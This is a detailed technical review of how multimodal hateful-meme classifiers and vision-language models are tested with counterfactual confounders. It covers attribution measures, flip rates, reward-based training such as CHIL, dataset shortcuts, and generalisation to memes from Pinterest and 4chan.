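A text-only classifier can't get a result above zero. It gives the hateful meme and the image confounder the same score, so these cancel, leaving minus the text confounder's score. For an image-only classifier, the scores of the hateful meme and the text confounder cancel, leaving minus the image confounder's score. A classifier that adds a text score and an image score also can't get above zero, as long as no combination of text and image has a negative score. But many classifiers then convert this sum into a probability. If the sums for the hateful meme and the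 two confounders are 4, −4 and −4, the probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.018. The result is about 0.95, even though the text and image don't interact before the conversion.

Miyanishi and Nguyen found 162 hateful memes with confounders in the Hateful Memes development set, 78 with an image confounder and 84 with a text confounder. Their formula requires both kinds for each meme, so they replaced the missing kind with random pictures or sentences from the dataset. Half of each comparison therefore lacks the control that a confounder provides. A random sentence is a much cruder change than a confounder, and probably easier for a classifier to recognise as harmless.

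One paper compared the memes that had a real image confounder with those that had a real text confounder. The difference between the two groups was larger for VisualBERT than for two other early-fusion networks, UNITER and Oscar, and the paper interprets this as a bias towards text. But it labels the two groups inconsistently, so the difference doesn't show whether the bias is towards text or images.

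The better evidence for its direction comes from a second measure, based on attention weights, which control how much each piece of the input affects the network's representation of the others. The researchers estimated how much these weights contributed to the classifier's score, separately for links within the text, within the image and between the two. They then subtracted the values for the harmless versions. In VisualBERT, links involving text stood out, and did so even more after the researchers replaced its central network with one trained only on text.

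The attention measure predicted the causal score well for VisualBERT, with an AUROC of 94.1 (chance is 50), but less well for UNITER (74.3) and poorly for Oscar (60.8). For Oscar, at least, attention is a poor guide to how the classifier's scores respond to a confounder.

### Which disagreements are real

LXMERT is a useful case, because researchers have applied most of these methods to it:

| Measure | Task | Result |
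|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one input deleted | questions about pictures | 31% without the image, 8% without the text |
| Perceptual Score | questions about pictures | 41.6 for text, 32.5 for the image |
| MM-SHAP | questions about pictures | 51.5% text |
| Additive projection | questions about pictures | accuracy falls from 70.3% to 40.5% |
| MM-SHAP | matching photographs and captions, correct caption | 35.5% text |
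| MM-SHAP | same task, wrong caption | 62.8% text |
| MM-SHAP | captions with one altered phrase | 41.9% text |

The Perceptual Score, which Gat and others proposed in 2021, measures how much accuracy falls when a random text or image replaces the original. Parcalabescu and Frank say their results contradict Gat's finding that LXMERT relies more on text. However, they compare MM-SHAP's 41.9% text share on captions with an altered phrase to a Perceptual Score for questions about pictures. On those questions, MM-SHAP gives text a 51.5% share, and text makes up 56% of the two Perceptual Scores combined. These results hardly conflict, since MM-SHAP typically varies by about 12 points from one example to the next.

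The additive projection is also consistent with the even split. Shapley values divide a joint effect equally between the two inputs that produce it, so a model that relies heavily on combinations of image and text will tend towards 50%. The projection shows that LXMERT did rely on them. A text share can also change with the examples used to measure it. The same network relied more on one input when the captions were correct and more on the other when they were wrong.

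For meme classifiers, the 83% text share and the finding that images count twice as much as text come from different networks and different memes, so both could be right. If CLIP reads the printed words, the 2020 baselines and the CLIP results don't conflict either.

The conflicting results for VisualBERT are harder to explain, because they can't be due only to the difference in memes. Guo and colleagues found larger gradients for the image, and they cite an earlier study by Hee and others that found the same on Hateful Memes. Miyanishi and Nguyen also used gradients on Hateful Memes, but found that VisualBERT leaned towards text. Their method may explain the disagreement. They added up gradients while raising the attention weights from zero to their full value, which makes the result less sensitive to a score that has levelled off. They also subtracted the values for harmless memes, so an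 image signal equally strong in hateful and harmless memes would cancel out.

The two groups may also have used differently trained versions of VisualBERT. Running both methods on the same version and confounder pairs would show whether their results still conflict. The flip rates on those pairs would show which method better predicts when the label changes.

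## Newer models and training on counterfactual pairs

A vision-language model such as Qwen2.5-VL or GPT-5.5 can label a meme from the picture and a written instruction, without training on labelled memes. It therefore has not learned from a meme dataset that "dishwasher" tends to indicate hate, although its general training may have left it with similar associations. Saha and colleagues tested several open models and GPT-5.5 this way, then trained three of the open models to combine pictures and words better.

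### Results with three prompts

The direct prompt asks whether a meme is harmful or benign and why. The step-by-step prompt has the model list the evidence, work out what the words mean in the scene shown, and then give a verdict. The describe-first prompt has the model describe the picture without the words, explain the words without the picture, and only then judge the meme. None of the prompts includes solved examples. All three supply the meme's words as typed text, so misreading the lettering can't explain the errors.

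The MuPHI test set has 96 memes, 48 of them harmful. With the direct prompt, the open models scored 45.9 to 67.3 in macro-F1, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.1. On Hateful Memes, GPT-5.5 scored 71.7. In a 2024 study by Aggarwal and colleagues, three classifiers trained on Hateful Memes scored between 62 and 66 on the same scale, though the selection of test memes may have differed.

Most of the open models did better on MuPHI when they described each input first. Qwen2.5-VL gained a great deal there, but not on the other datasets (Harm-C has memes about Covid-19 and Harm-P has memes about US politics):

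| Prompt for Qwen2.5-VL | MuPHI | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 47.6 | 53.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| Step by step | 53.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| Describe first | 75.6 | 49.8 | 35.4 | 39.7 |

MuPHI's memes combine ordinary objects with short phrases, so an accurate description of each part may be most of what a model needs. Memes from the other three datasets often refer to specific people and events, so describing visible details, such as a politician's suit, doesn't help a model that can't identify the politician.

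GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the describe-first prompt, dropping from 81.1 to 77.7. The prompt corrected two of its errors and introduced five new ones, all on harmful memes. With only seven changed labels, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost half the time. In one of the new errors, GPT-5.5 combined the image and text correctly but still got the label wrong. Under both prompts, it explained how the words sexualised the picture, but with the describe-first prompt it applied a narrower idea of harm and called the meme benign.

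The open models made the opposite error, flagging too many benign memes. With the direct prompt, they recognised 87.5% to 97.8% of the harmful memes but passed only 15% to 47.9% of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 recognised 72.9% of the harmful memes and passed 89.6% of the benign ones. Part of the over-flagging may come from the prompt, which introduces the model as "an expert in implicit harm detection" and includes a request for "the exact cross-modal harm mechanism" even when the meme is benign.

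### How often an edit changes the verdict

Saha and colleagues also ran flip tests on 457 MuPHI pairs, in which the text changes, and 1,050 Hateful Memes pairs, in which the image changes. The best correct flip rate, meaning the share of pairs in which a model labeled both memes correctly, was 35% on MuPHI and 25% on Hateful Memes.

These low rates don't necessarily mean that the models ignored the edited part. To solve a pair, a model must label the benign member as benign, so a model that does this for 30% of benign memes can solve at most 30% of pairs. The open models tend to call memes harmful, which would keep their correct flip rates low even if they used all of the text and image.

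It isn't clear how GPT-5.5 did on these pairs, because the paper gives individual flip rates only in a chart and the text doesn't mention whether GPT-5.5 is one of the models shown. Its inclusion is doubtful because GPT-5.5 labelled 78 of the 96 test memes correctly, or 81%. On complete pairs, the correct flip rate is at least twice the accuracy minus one, so the same accuracy would give a rate of at least 62%, far above the reported maximum of 35%. Either the flip test left GPT-5.5 out, or the 457 pairs were much harder for it than the test memes.

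*VisualFLIP*, the set of picture puzzles by Zhu and colleagues, gives another reason not to judge the newest models by the open ones. It includes two of the models that Saha and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, which solved 9.2% and 17.6% of the pairs. GPT-5.5 solved 78.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best result, 81.2%. GPT-5.5 was weaker when the edit changed a position (68.0%) or a visible rule (65.3%) than when it changed a count (85.6%). A model that misses most changes in a puzzle will probably miss many in memes too, although the tasks differ. The results don't cover models later than GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, and those may perform differently.

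### Why 35% and 25% do not measure a text-image gap

The best rate was ten points higher for changed text than for changed images, and the 2024 study found a gap in the same direction. But the two sets of pairs differ in more than whether the text or the image was edited. MuPHI uses generated images and covers several kinds of harm, while Hateful Memes uses stock photographs and covers only hate. MuPHI also replaces the whole phrase, while the Hateful Memes annotators looked for the smallest change that would flip the label.

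The size of the difference also depends heavily on the model. After training on labels, InternVL3 solved 59.3% of the MuPHI pairs and 28.8% of the Hateful Memes pairs, a difference of 30.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL solved 21.3% and 16.3%, a difference of 5 points. If this difference measured reliance on text, InternVL3 would rely on text far more than Qwen2.5-VL, even though InternVL3 also responded correctly to a changed image more often.

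Hateful Memes has both text and image confounders, so it can support a fairer comparison. Running the flip test on both kinds, using only hateful memes that have both, would hold the source and the original meme constant. The two sets of memes would then no longer differ in subject and style, though the two edits could still differ in difficulty.

*VSCBench* (2025), which tests whether a model answers safe requests and refuses unsafe ones, changes both images and text, but not on comparable material. Its image-centred part pairs the same text with two similar-looking pictures, one safe and one unsafe, such as an edible mushroom and a poisonous one. Its text-centred part pairs questions containing alarming words such as "kill" with unrelated harmless pictures, such as one of a Python program. A model could handle the text-centred part without using the picture, so a difference between the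 two scores would not show which input it neglects. Saha and colleagues also cite VLSU, a 2026 safety benchmark by Palaskar and others. Its subtitle indicates that it is about how well models understand an image and text jointly, not whether they respond more to one kind of edit.

Commercial models sometimes refuse to answer, which complicates testing. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, counted 144 refusals on about 500 memes from Hateful Memes and attributed half to the picture alone and half to the text. A refusal caused by the picture alone would recur however the text changed, so a flip test has to count refusals separately from labels.

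### Showing the difficult memes more often

The obvious remedy for a shortcut is to train on examples where it fails. Hateful Memes includes such examples, as 3,200 of its 8,500 training memes are confounders. UNITER trained on all of them but still did badly when the image had changed. In 2020, Lippe and colleagues made image confounders three times as likely to appear in each training batch.

Adding the extra confounders alone did not help. A group of UNITER classifiers trained on different parts of the data had an AUROC of 79.81 on the development set without them and 79.64 with them. Also weighting errors on hateful memes 1.8 times as heavily raised the score to 80.01. On the first test set, this version scored 78.60, against 74.73 for a single UNITER. The paper credits the changes in training with helping the model generalise, but it gives no test score for the group without those changes,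 so the improvement may come mostly from averaging several classifiers.

Repeating confounders doesn't necessarily penalise a text-only classifier. If a sentence appears once over the hateful picture and three times over the harmless one, a classifier that always labels it harmless is right three times out of four. Extra copies of the harmless meme may only change which label the classifier gives the sentence.

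Lippe and colleagues also tried a more direct method, called margin ranking loss. It compares each meme with its image confounder, or with a random meme of the opposite label if it has none. For a hateful meme with score s and a harmless one with score t, the loss is

loss = max(0, m − (s − t))

where m is the required margin. Suppose m is 0.2. If a classifier gives the skunk meme 0.8 and the roses meme 0.7, the loss is 0.1. A text-only classifier gives both memes the same score, so its loss is always 0.2, and it can reduce this only by using the picture. In principle, then, the method penalises exactly the behaviour that image confounders are meant to expose. In practice, the test AUROC fell from 79.06 to 78.14.

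A third attempt used dropout, which randomly disables connections during training so that a network can't depend too much on any of them. The researchers applied more dropout to the links between words than to the links between words and picture, but this didn't improve the results either.

All of these AUROCs are for whole datasets, so they don't show how often the classifiers labelled an image confounder correctly before and after each change. Upsampling might have reduced the reliance on text while making other memes harder to classify, which would leave the overall AUROC about the same.

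### Adding neutral versions of hateful memes

Singh and colleagues added new examples instead of repeating old ones. They trained ten models on Hateful Memes, then trained them again with their 2,479 neutral memes included. The measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size:

| Model | Input | F1, original data | F1, with neutral memes | Change in accuracy |
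|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | text | 54.96 | 58.54 | −0.09 |
| BERT | text | 55.50 | 57.95 | −0.88 |
| RoBERTa | text | 47.18 | 52.54 | −1.84 |
| ViT | image | 53.28 | 53.58 | +2.00 |
| BEiT | image | 53.38 | 55.43 | +0.69 |
| DeiT | image | 52.58 | 51.99 | +1.71 |
| CLIP | both | 47.71 | 51.77 | +0.22 |
| SmolVLM | both | 51.12 | 54.53 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | both | 60.08 | 62.01 | +0.66 |
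| Qwen2-VL (7B) | both | 69.59 | 71.31 | +1.09 |

The text-only models gained most from the neutral memes, 3.8 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the models that use both inputs. The paper concludes that these memes encourage "deeper semantic reasoning", but a text-only model can't learn to relate words to a picture, so its gain must have another cause. All three text-only models also lost some accuracy, which suggests that they mainly became more balanced between the two labels. For the two Qwen models, the gains are no larger than the paper's margins of error, which are around two points on each score.

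The neutral memes may still have weakened a shortcut within the text, because they put the names of attacked groups in friendly captions, and even BERT can learn from that. This should reduce false alarms on harmless posts that mention those groups, which would be useful for moderation. But a model can learn this without relating the words to the picture.

Qwen2.5-VL had a higher F1 without any training on memes (63.79) than after training on either version of the data.

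### CHIL: rewarding the explanation

Saha and colleagues' training method, CHIL, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to output the correct label as a single token. In the second, it writes a description of the meme, an inference about its meaning and a verdict, and receives a reward for the result. The method compares eight answers to the same meme and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, a procedure called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

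A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. A second, smaller language model then marks the explanation from 0 to 3 on three points: whether it connects a specific part of the picture with a specific part of the text, whether each step rests on evidence it has stated, and whether the verdict follows. Dividing the total by 9 gives a mark q between 0 and 1. The full reward is

reward = ±1 + 0.4 × c × q

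where c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0.25 for a wrong one. An explanation with marks of 2, 3 and 1 has a q of 0.67, so it earns 1.27 if the verdict is correct and −0.93 if it is wrong. Good reasoning therefore can't make up for a wrong label. But if all eight answers have the correct label, only the marks for reasoning separate them.

The marking model is not given the picture and is instructed not to judge whether the description is true. An explanation that mistook the skunk for a cat could therefore get full marks if its argument was coherent. CHIL also rewards each meme separately, without comparing the two in a pair, so the pairs matter only because the training data contain both members. Unlike margin ranking loss, it adds no penalty when a text-only classifier gives both memes the same label.

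The researchers measured flip rates after the first stage and again after the second:

| Model | Edited part | Flip rate | Correct flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | text (MuPHI) | 21.5% → 25.4% | 21.3% → 25.1% |
| InternVL3 | text (MuPHI) | 59.5% → 59.7% | 59.3% → 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | image (Hateful Memes) | 18.5% → 30.9% | 16.3% → 20.6% |
| InternVL3 | image (Hateful Memes) | 31.3% → 31.6% | 28.8% → 29.3% |

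Correct flips on changed text increased most for Qwen2.5-VL, by 3.8 points. On changed images, they increased most for Qwen3-VL, by 5.4 points. Wrong-way flips made up only 0.7 points of the 6.1-point rise in Qwen3-VL's total flip rate on changed images, so its accuracy on those pairs rose by a little over 2 points. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on changed images fell because its wrong-way flips increased more than its correct ones. InternVL3 hardly changed on either set. After training, Qwen2.5-VL still gave both memes the same label in about three quarters of the MuPHI pairs.

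That result is hard to reconcile with the same model's macro-F1 of 96.9 on the MuPHI test set after training with CHIL on MuPHI. On complete pairs, 97% accuracy would require a correct flip rate of at least 94%, well above the observed 25%. Either the model in the flip test was trained differently, or the pairs are very unlike the test memes. High scores on the MuPHI test set therefore don't guarantee that a model can solve MuPHI's own pairs.

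### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Saha and colleagues trained each of the three models on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. When the training data came from MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, CHIL outperformed label training in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 macro-F1 points. This consistency is impressive, but the comparisons are not independent because they share the same few models and test sets.

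The average leaves out training on Hateful Memes, the dataset with the most carefully made image confounders. This training produced the largest improvement on the dataset's own memes and the worst transfer to other datasets. Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes rose by 8.9 points on average, but scores on other datasets fell in seven of nine comparisons. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rose from 60.4 to 78.5 on Hateful Memes and fell from 66.5 to 49.6 on MuPHI. With these nine comparisons included, the average gain on unfamiliar datasets is less than one point. The researchers suggest that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes caused the poor transfer, because the reward reinforces whatever patterns are in the labels.

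The reward for reasoning doesn't seem to be responsible for the gains on unfamiliar data. To test its contribution, the researchers trained the models on MuPHI with a reward for the verdict alone. The average macro-F1 scores on the three other datasets were as follows:

| Model | Label training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.2 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
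| Qwen2.5-VL | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| InternVL3 | 57.7 | 55.5 | 53.9 |

For the two Qwen models, essentially all of the improvement came from the reward for the verdict. InternVL3 got worse with either reward, which contradicts the main results, where it improved on every unfamiliar dataset after training on MuPHI. Variation between training runs may partly explain the discrepancy, since scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

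The explanations did improve slightly. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded them against explanations that people had checked. The reward for reasoning raised the average grade by 0.030 to 0.077. The paper reports these as gains of 3.0 to 7.7 points, but the highest possible average is 2.6, so they amount to 1% to 3% of the scale.

The scores are more useful for showing where the models have trouble. After label training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 3.00 out of 3 for identifying the relevant words and 2.65 for the relevant parts of the picture, but only 2.15 for explaining why the combination was harmful. After training to imitate written explanations, it correctly described a meme's picture of a machine printing $100 bills and its phrase "look like a million bucks", but called the meme a benign message of "financial empowerment" and missed that the picture and phrase together suggested counterfeiting.

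### Combining the inputs or learning the dataset

Training on MuPHI can raise scores in two ways. A model may learn to judge what a phrase means in a particular scene, or it may learn only to recognize the encouraging tone of MuPHI's benign phrases, which would work on the MuPHI test set even if the model ignored the picture.

ProCap and RGCL, two older kinds of meme classifier, did well on MuPHI without learning much that transferred to other datasets. After training on MuPHI, they scored 89.6 and 90.2 on its test set, higher than GPT-5.5 did without training, but averaged 41.8 and 37.7 on the other three datasets. A vision-language model trained on the same labels scored 91.6 on MuPHI and averaged 59.6 on the others. Some of the drop is unavoidable because "harmful" means different things in the four datasets, but the vision-language model still averaged about 20 points more than the older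 classifiers on the other three, despite scoring nearly the same on MuPHI.

An earlier form of the method, called MuPHIRM, scored well on a harder test, but the result doesn't show that the model can recognise a new category of harm. The researchers left one category out of the training data and tested the model on that category alone. For hate speech, macro-F1 was 39.7 after label training and 48.1 with MuPHIRM. All the memes in this test were harmful, so the maximum is 50, and the scores mean that the models recognised about 66% and 93% of them. With no benign memes in the test, a model that had only learned the style of MuPHI's benign phrases, and labelled everything else harmful, would also score very well.

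The results on Hateful Memes are better evidence that models learn something general from MuPHI. Qwen2.5-VL scored 53.0 there with the direct prompt, 58.5 after label training on MuPHI and 64.2 after a further stage of reward training on MuPHI. The last score is higher than the 60.4 it reached after label training on Hateful Memes. The model can't have gained this by recognizing MuPHI's encouraging tone, because other people wrote the harmless captions in Hateful Memes, in a different style. It may have learned to relate words to pictures, or it may just have called fewer harmless memes harmful, which would raise macro-F1 without any better use of the picture.

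Other rewards have targeted the picture more directly, but with little improvement so far. Zhu and colleagues tested five models that developers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning, most of them to inspect parts of an image with tools. These models solved between 7.1% and 10.6% of the picture pairs, compared with 9.2% for the original. Zhu and colleagues also explored a method that hides the decisive part of the picture during training and rewards the model if its output changes. This rewards sensitivity to the picture, but a model can become more sensitive without becoming more accurate, as Qwen2.5-VL's wrong-way flips on Hateful Memes show.

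Researchers could separate the two kinds of learning by training a model only on pairs with changed text and measuring its flip rates on pairs with changed images. A model that had learned only the style of harmless phrases would have a correct flip rate of zero on the image pairs, however well it did on its training pairs. A model that had learned to relate the phrase to the scene would solve more of the image pairs than before training, with no matching rise in wrong-way flips.

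## What confounder tests cannot show

A classifier that still labels a meme hateful after the picture has changed may not have used the new picture, or it may have used it but lacked the information needed to interpret it. Missing knowledge may have affected the results of the 2024 study, where recognising Anne Frank in place of Hitler may have been much harder than detecting that a rewritten sentence lacked a suspicious word.

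### Edits of unequal difficulty

Scores depend heavily on the kind of edit, even when only the words change. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can choose a photograph's correct caption over a slightly altered one, so guessing scores 50%. One version of CLIP chose correctly 94% of the time when the edit replaced an object, 79% when it replaced an attribute such as a colour, 65% when it replaced a relation between objects, and 60% when it swapped two objects. People scored at least 97% on all four kinds of edit.

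That 34-point range comes from one model and edits to one input. A similar gap between text and image confounders could therefore be due to the kinds of edit, even if the classifier relied equally on both inputs.

Saha and colleagues chose memes whose harm follows from what is visible and written, whereas memes in the Hateful Memes dataset sometimes require knowledge of old television shows or other niche references. They argue that a model that fails on their memes must therefore have failed to combine image and text. This is plausible for an image of a machine printing banknotes, which most models can probably recognise. But their pairs change only the text, so the argument doesn't apply to pairs that change a face, where missing knowledge is most likely.

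If a model can answer questions, testers could ask it who is pictured. If it can name Anne Frank from the photograph and say who she was, but still calls the meme hateful, missing knowledge is not a good explanation for the error. For an older classifier that only outputs a label, testers could train a small network on its image features to tell the two people apart. If the network fails, the features probably don't contain the information needed to solve the pair.

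### Edits that only make memes harmless

Every confounder is a hateful meme edited to be harmless. A classifier that could detect edited memes and labeled them all harmless would classify every pair correctly without identifying what made the originals hateful.

Something similar happened with CLIP. Researchers had tried to improve it by training it further on "hard negatives", captions altered so that they no longer fit the picture, such as "blue grass" for a picture of brown grass. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added "hard positives", which are altered captions that still fit, such as "chestnut grass". The usual test requires a model to score the original caption above the hard negative. Their stricter test requires it to score both correct captions above the hard negative. They also measured how often a model put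 one correct caption above the hard negative and the other below it, which they call brittleness. These are the results, in percent, when the edit replaced a word or phrase:

| Model | Usual test | Stricter test | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| DAC-LLM (CLIP trained on hard negatives and varied captions) | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
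| CLIP trained on hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| CLIP trained on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 |

On the stricter test, CLIP's score dropped by 14.9 points on replaced words and by 10.9 points on a second set in which words changed places. The score for guessing dropped by 16.7 points because the stricter test has two conditions, so CLIP did no worse relative to guessing than before. The paper nevertheless treats CLIP's drops as evidence of poor understanding.

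DAC-LLM beat CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only 2 on the stricter one. Its average score was 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for hard negatives and 0.131 for hard positives, so it lowered its scores slightly more for changes that kept the meaning than for changes that altered it. Kamath and colleagues explain that every minimally altered caption in hard-negative training is wrong, so a model can learn to detect alterations without learning which ones change the meaning.

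Training on hard positives as well improved results on the stricter test, but the benefit was narrow. A version trained only on captions with replaced words was more brittle than the original CLIP on captions with swapped words (26.5% compared with 21.7%).

Memes need the same kind of control. Replacing the skunk with an overflowing dustbin leaves "love the way you smell today" an insult, so the new meme is a bad confounder but a good hard positive. A classifier that uses the picture and text together should change its label when roses replace the skunk and keep it when the dustbin does. If it labels both new memes harmless, it may be changing its label for any unfamiliar picture.

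The problem is less serious when a classifier sees each meme by itself and has never seen the original, because it has nothing to compare the meme with and because Kiela and colleagues rebuilt the originals and the confounders with the same tool. But a classifier trained on Hateful Memes has seen thousands of confounders, all labelled harmless, which is close to DAC-LLM's situation. The classifier could learn to treat whatever distinguishes confounders as a sign that a meme is harmless.

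### Traces left by construction

Edited examples often share flaws that can be detected without the picture. Hsieh and colleagues examined three older caption tests whose wrong captions were generated by simple rules, which produced phrases like "olives and grapes inside a plate" as well as ungrammatical strings of words. They gave only the captions to two programs, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, one of these programs beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

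For their own test, they had ChatGPT write more natural wrong captions, and people removed any that fit the picture. They then balanced the remaining examples. Suppose the correct caption is more plausible by some amount in 300 examples, and the wrong caption is more plausible by the same amount in 100. Keeping all 100 and a random 100 of the 300 makes plausibility useless as a cue. After this step, both blind programs scored between 49% and 50%.

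The cleaner test also showed a smaller benefit from training with hard negatives. On rule-made captions, CLIP scored 77.1% after ordinary further training and 94.5% after training with hard negatives made by replacing words. On the new captions, the scores were 84.8% and 88.3%. Most of the apparent improvement on the rule-made captions probably came from learning to spot badly made captions.

Hateful Memes has a different weakness, because its confounders reuse pictures and sentences. In the skunk example, the skunk picture and the sentence "love the way you smell today" each appear twice, while the picture of roses and the sentence about skunks each appear once. Only the insulting meme combines a repeated picture with a repeated sentence. A program that counted repetitions across the dataset could label all three memes correctly without processing their meaning. With access to the training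 labels, it could also guess that a test meme is harmless if it has the same sentence as a hateful training meme but a new picture.

At least one competitor seems to have used clues of this sort. Zhong (2020), in *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech*, extracted rules from the training set and used them to adjust the classifier's probabilities or create provisional labels, mainly to improve results on difficult memes. According to Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, the method exploits a simple statistical bias in how the dataset was made. (Both papers describe it as the winning solution, but the competition's official table of winners doesn't include it.)

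Testers can easily stop a classifier from counting repetitions in the test set by showing it one meme at a time, but they can't undo what it learned from repetitions in training. *MARMOT* (2021), a paper on another multimodal classifier, notes that the data Facebook AI released don't specify which memes are confounders, so researchers who want flip rates must match the pairs themselves. A program can still look for repeated images and sentences without knowing which memes are confounders.

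Generated text can leave traces too, such as the encouraging tone of MuPHI's harmless phrases. Testers could reduce these traces by balancing the data, for example by keeping equal numbers of pairs in which the harmless phrase is more cheerful or less cheerful than the harmful one. But balancing removes only the traces that someone has thought to measure.

### What a classifier with one input can prove

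If a text-only classifier does well, the words predict the label, but a classifier trained on both images and text may still use the images.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this inference on sentence pairs. A network given only the second sentence, the hypothesis, correctly classified its relation to the unseen premise 70% of the time. A network given both sentences scored 91%. The researchers took 300 examples that looked easy to solve by a shortcut because the hypothesis-only network or a simple word-based model had got them right. They then changed the correct label of each example by rewriting only the premise.

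A network that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer every time. The network trained on both sentences gave the new correct answer for about 73% of the edited examples, although its training data was full of hypothesis cues. The word-based model was correct on 16%. On a related task with another 300 edited examples, the network trained on both sentences scored about 75%.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the network used the premise but not reliably. It scored 18 points lower on the edited examples than on ordinary ones, and in some cases it still assigned high confidence to the old label. It also did much worse on one kind of edit than on the others. Accuracy was only 42% when the new premise turned a neutral pair into an entailment, compared with 90% when it turned a contradiction into an entailment.

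*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) also distinguishes between a cue in the data and a model's use of it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a direct way to test whether a model uses a cue, applied to AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. The test moves a misleading cue within the record and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. With memes, a tester could add "dishwasher" to a harmless caption about a kitchen and see whether the classifier now calls the meme hateful.

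If text-only and image-only classifiers both do badly, the dataset may still contain a shortcut that needs both inputs. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Neither word reveals the label by itself, but a network that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

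A milder version occurs in real data. A network given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The extra noun therefore solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone had not. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun "camera". People would see no contradiction between the two, but in the training data children near cameras tend to be smiling.

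A meme classifier could also pass a confounder test by using a shortcut. Suppose it flags any meme that contains the word "dishwasher" and shows a woman. It would correctly flag a sexist meme with both, and it would correctly leave unflagged the same sentence over a picture of an appliance and the original picture with new words. It would also wrongly flag an advertisement showing a female plumber who offers dishwasher repair. Kiela and colleagues designed their dataset so that "only multimodal models can succeed", but that design does not exclude this classifier, because it uses both image and text.

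### Identical labels from different rules

Another classifier might infer that the words equate the woman with an appliance. It would give the original meme and both confounders the same labels as the classifier that looks for "dishwasher" and a woman, so the results would not distinguish the two. They also do not distinguish an additive classifier from one that relates the inputs.

The plumber's advertisement would distinguish between these two explanations, and each further kind of edit rules out more. But a finite set of labels always fits more than one rule. Shapley values and attention weights can suggest which rule the model uses, but they sometimes conflict. A written explanation from the model doesn't establish the rule either, since the stated reasons may have had no effect on the label.

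If two classifiers would agree on every meme that people post, a moderation team can use either, even if the classifiers differ in ways those memes don't reveal. The difference becomes important when users change their habits, for instance by putting a familiar insult on a new picture. A good confounder test is meant to anticipate such changes.

### Constructed and circulating memes

The test may still not represent what people post. Kirk and colleagues collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest and compared them with those in Facebook's dataset. They estimate that 95.6% of the Facebook memes are traditional ones, with words over a picture, compared with 77.3% on Pinterest. Another 15.3% of the Pinterest memes were text alone, for which an image confounder makes little sense, and 7.4% were screenshots.

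Facebook also supplies each meme's words as typed text. On Pinterest, software had to read them from the image, which introduces errors. To separate the two problems, the researchers tested classifiers trained on Facebook memes under three conditions. The scores are F1 for detecting hate:

| Classifier | Facebook, supplied text | Facebook, text read by software | Pinterest, text read by software |
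|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | .499 | .471 | .377 |
| MMBT | .396 | .328 | .351 |
| ConcatBERT | .321 | .278 | .184 |
| BERT, text only | .408 | .320 | .327 |
| Image only | .226 | .226 | .351 |
| CLIP features with a simple classifier | .556 | .556 | .569 |

Late fusion's score fell by .028 when software extracted the text from the memes, and by another .094 when the memes came from Pinterest. The paper reports that all three multimodal classifiers did worse on Pinterest memes than on Facebook memes with the same kind of text, but MMBT did slightly better.

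The paper also describes CLIP as generalising very well, but CLIP's scores, though the highest, are hardly impressive. In each sample, 37% of the memes were labelled hateful, so calling every meme hateful would give an F1 of .54, barely below CLIP's .569 on Pinterest.

The Pinterest labels are also unreliable because they come from search terms. A picture found with "sexist memes" counts as hateful, and one found with "wholesome memes" does not. Some apparent errors may be correct judgements of mislabelled memes.

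Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) found a larger failure in *Feels Bad Man*. They trained UNITER on Hateful Memes and tested it on 1,751 memes from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, of which 750 were hateful. AUROC was 0.56, close to chance. UNITER found 24% of the hateful memes, and 54% of the memes it flagged were hateful, for an F1 of 0.33. When the researchers instead trained it on about 2,000 memes from 4chan and tested it on other memes from the site, AUROC was 0.99 and F1 was 0.95.

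They conclude that Facebook's memes don't adequately represent hate elsewhere. The near-chance result supports this, but a score of 0.99 is suspiciously high for a task that people find hard. Viral memes often circulate in many similar versions, so some test memes may have closely resembled training memes. If so, UNITER had learned to recognise a few popular images, which would not help it with new ones.

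The same paper claims that pictures provide more information than words. That claim rests partly on an experiment in which every hateful training meme came from 4chan and every harmless one came from Facebook, so the classifier could learn to identify the website. In one version, all of the Facebook memes and none of the 4chan memes had text, so detecting text would have been enough to separate the two classes.

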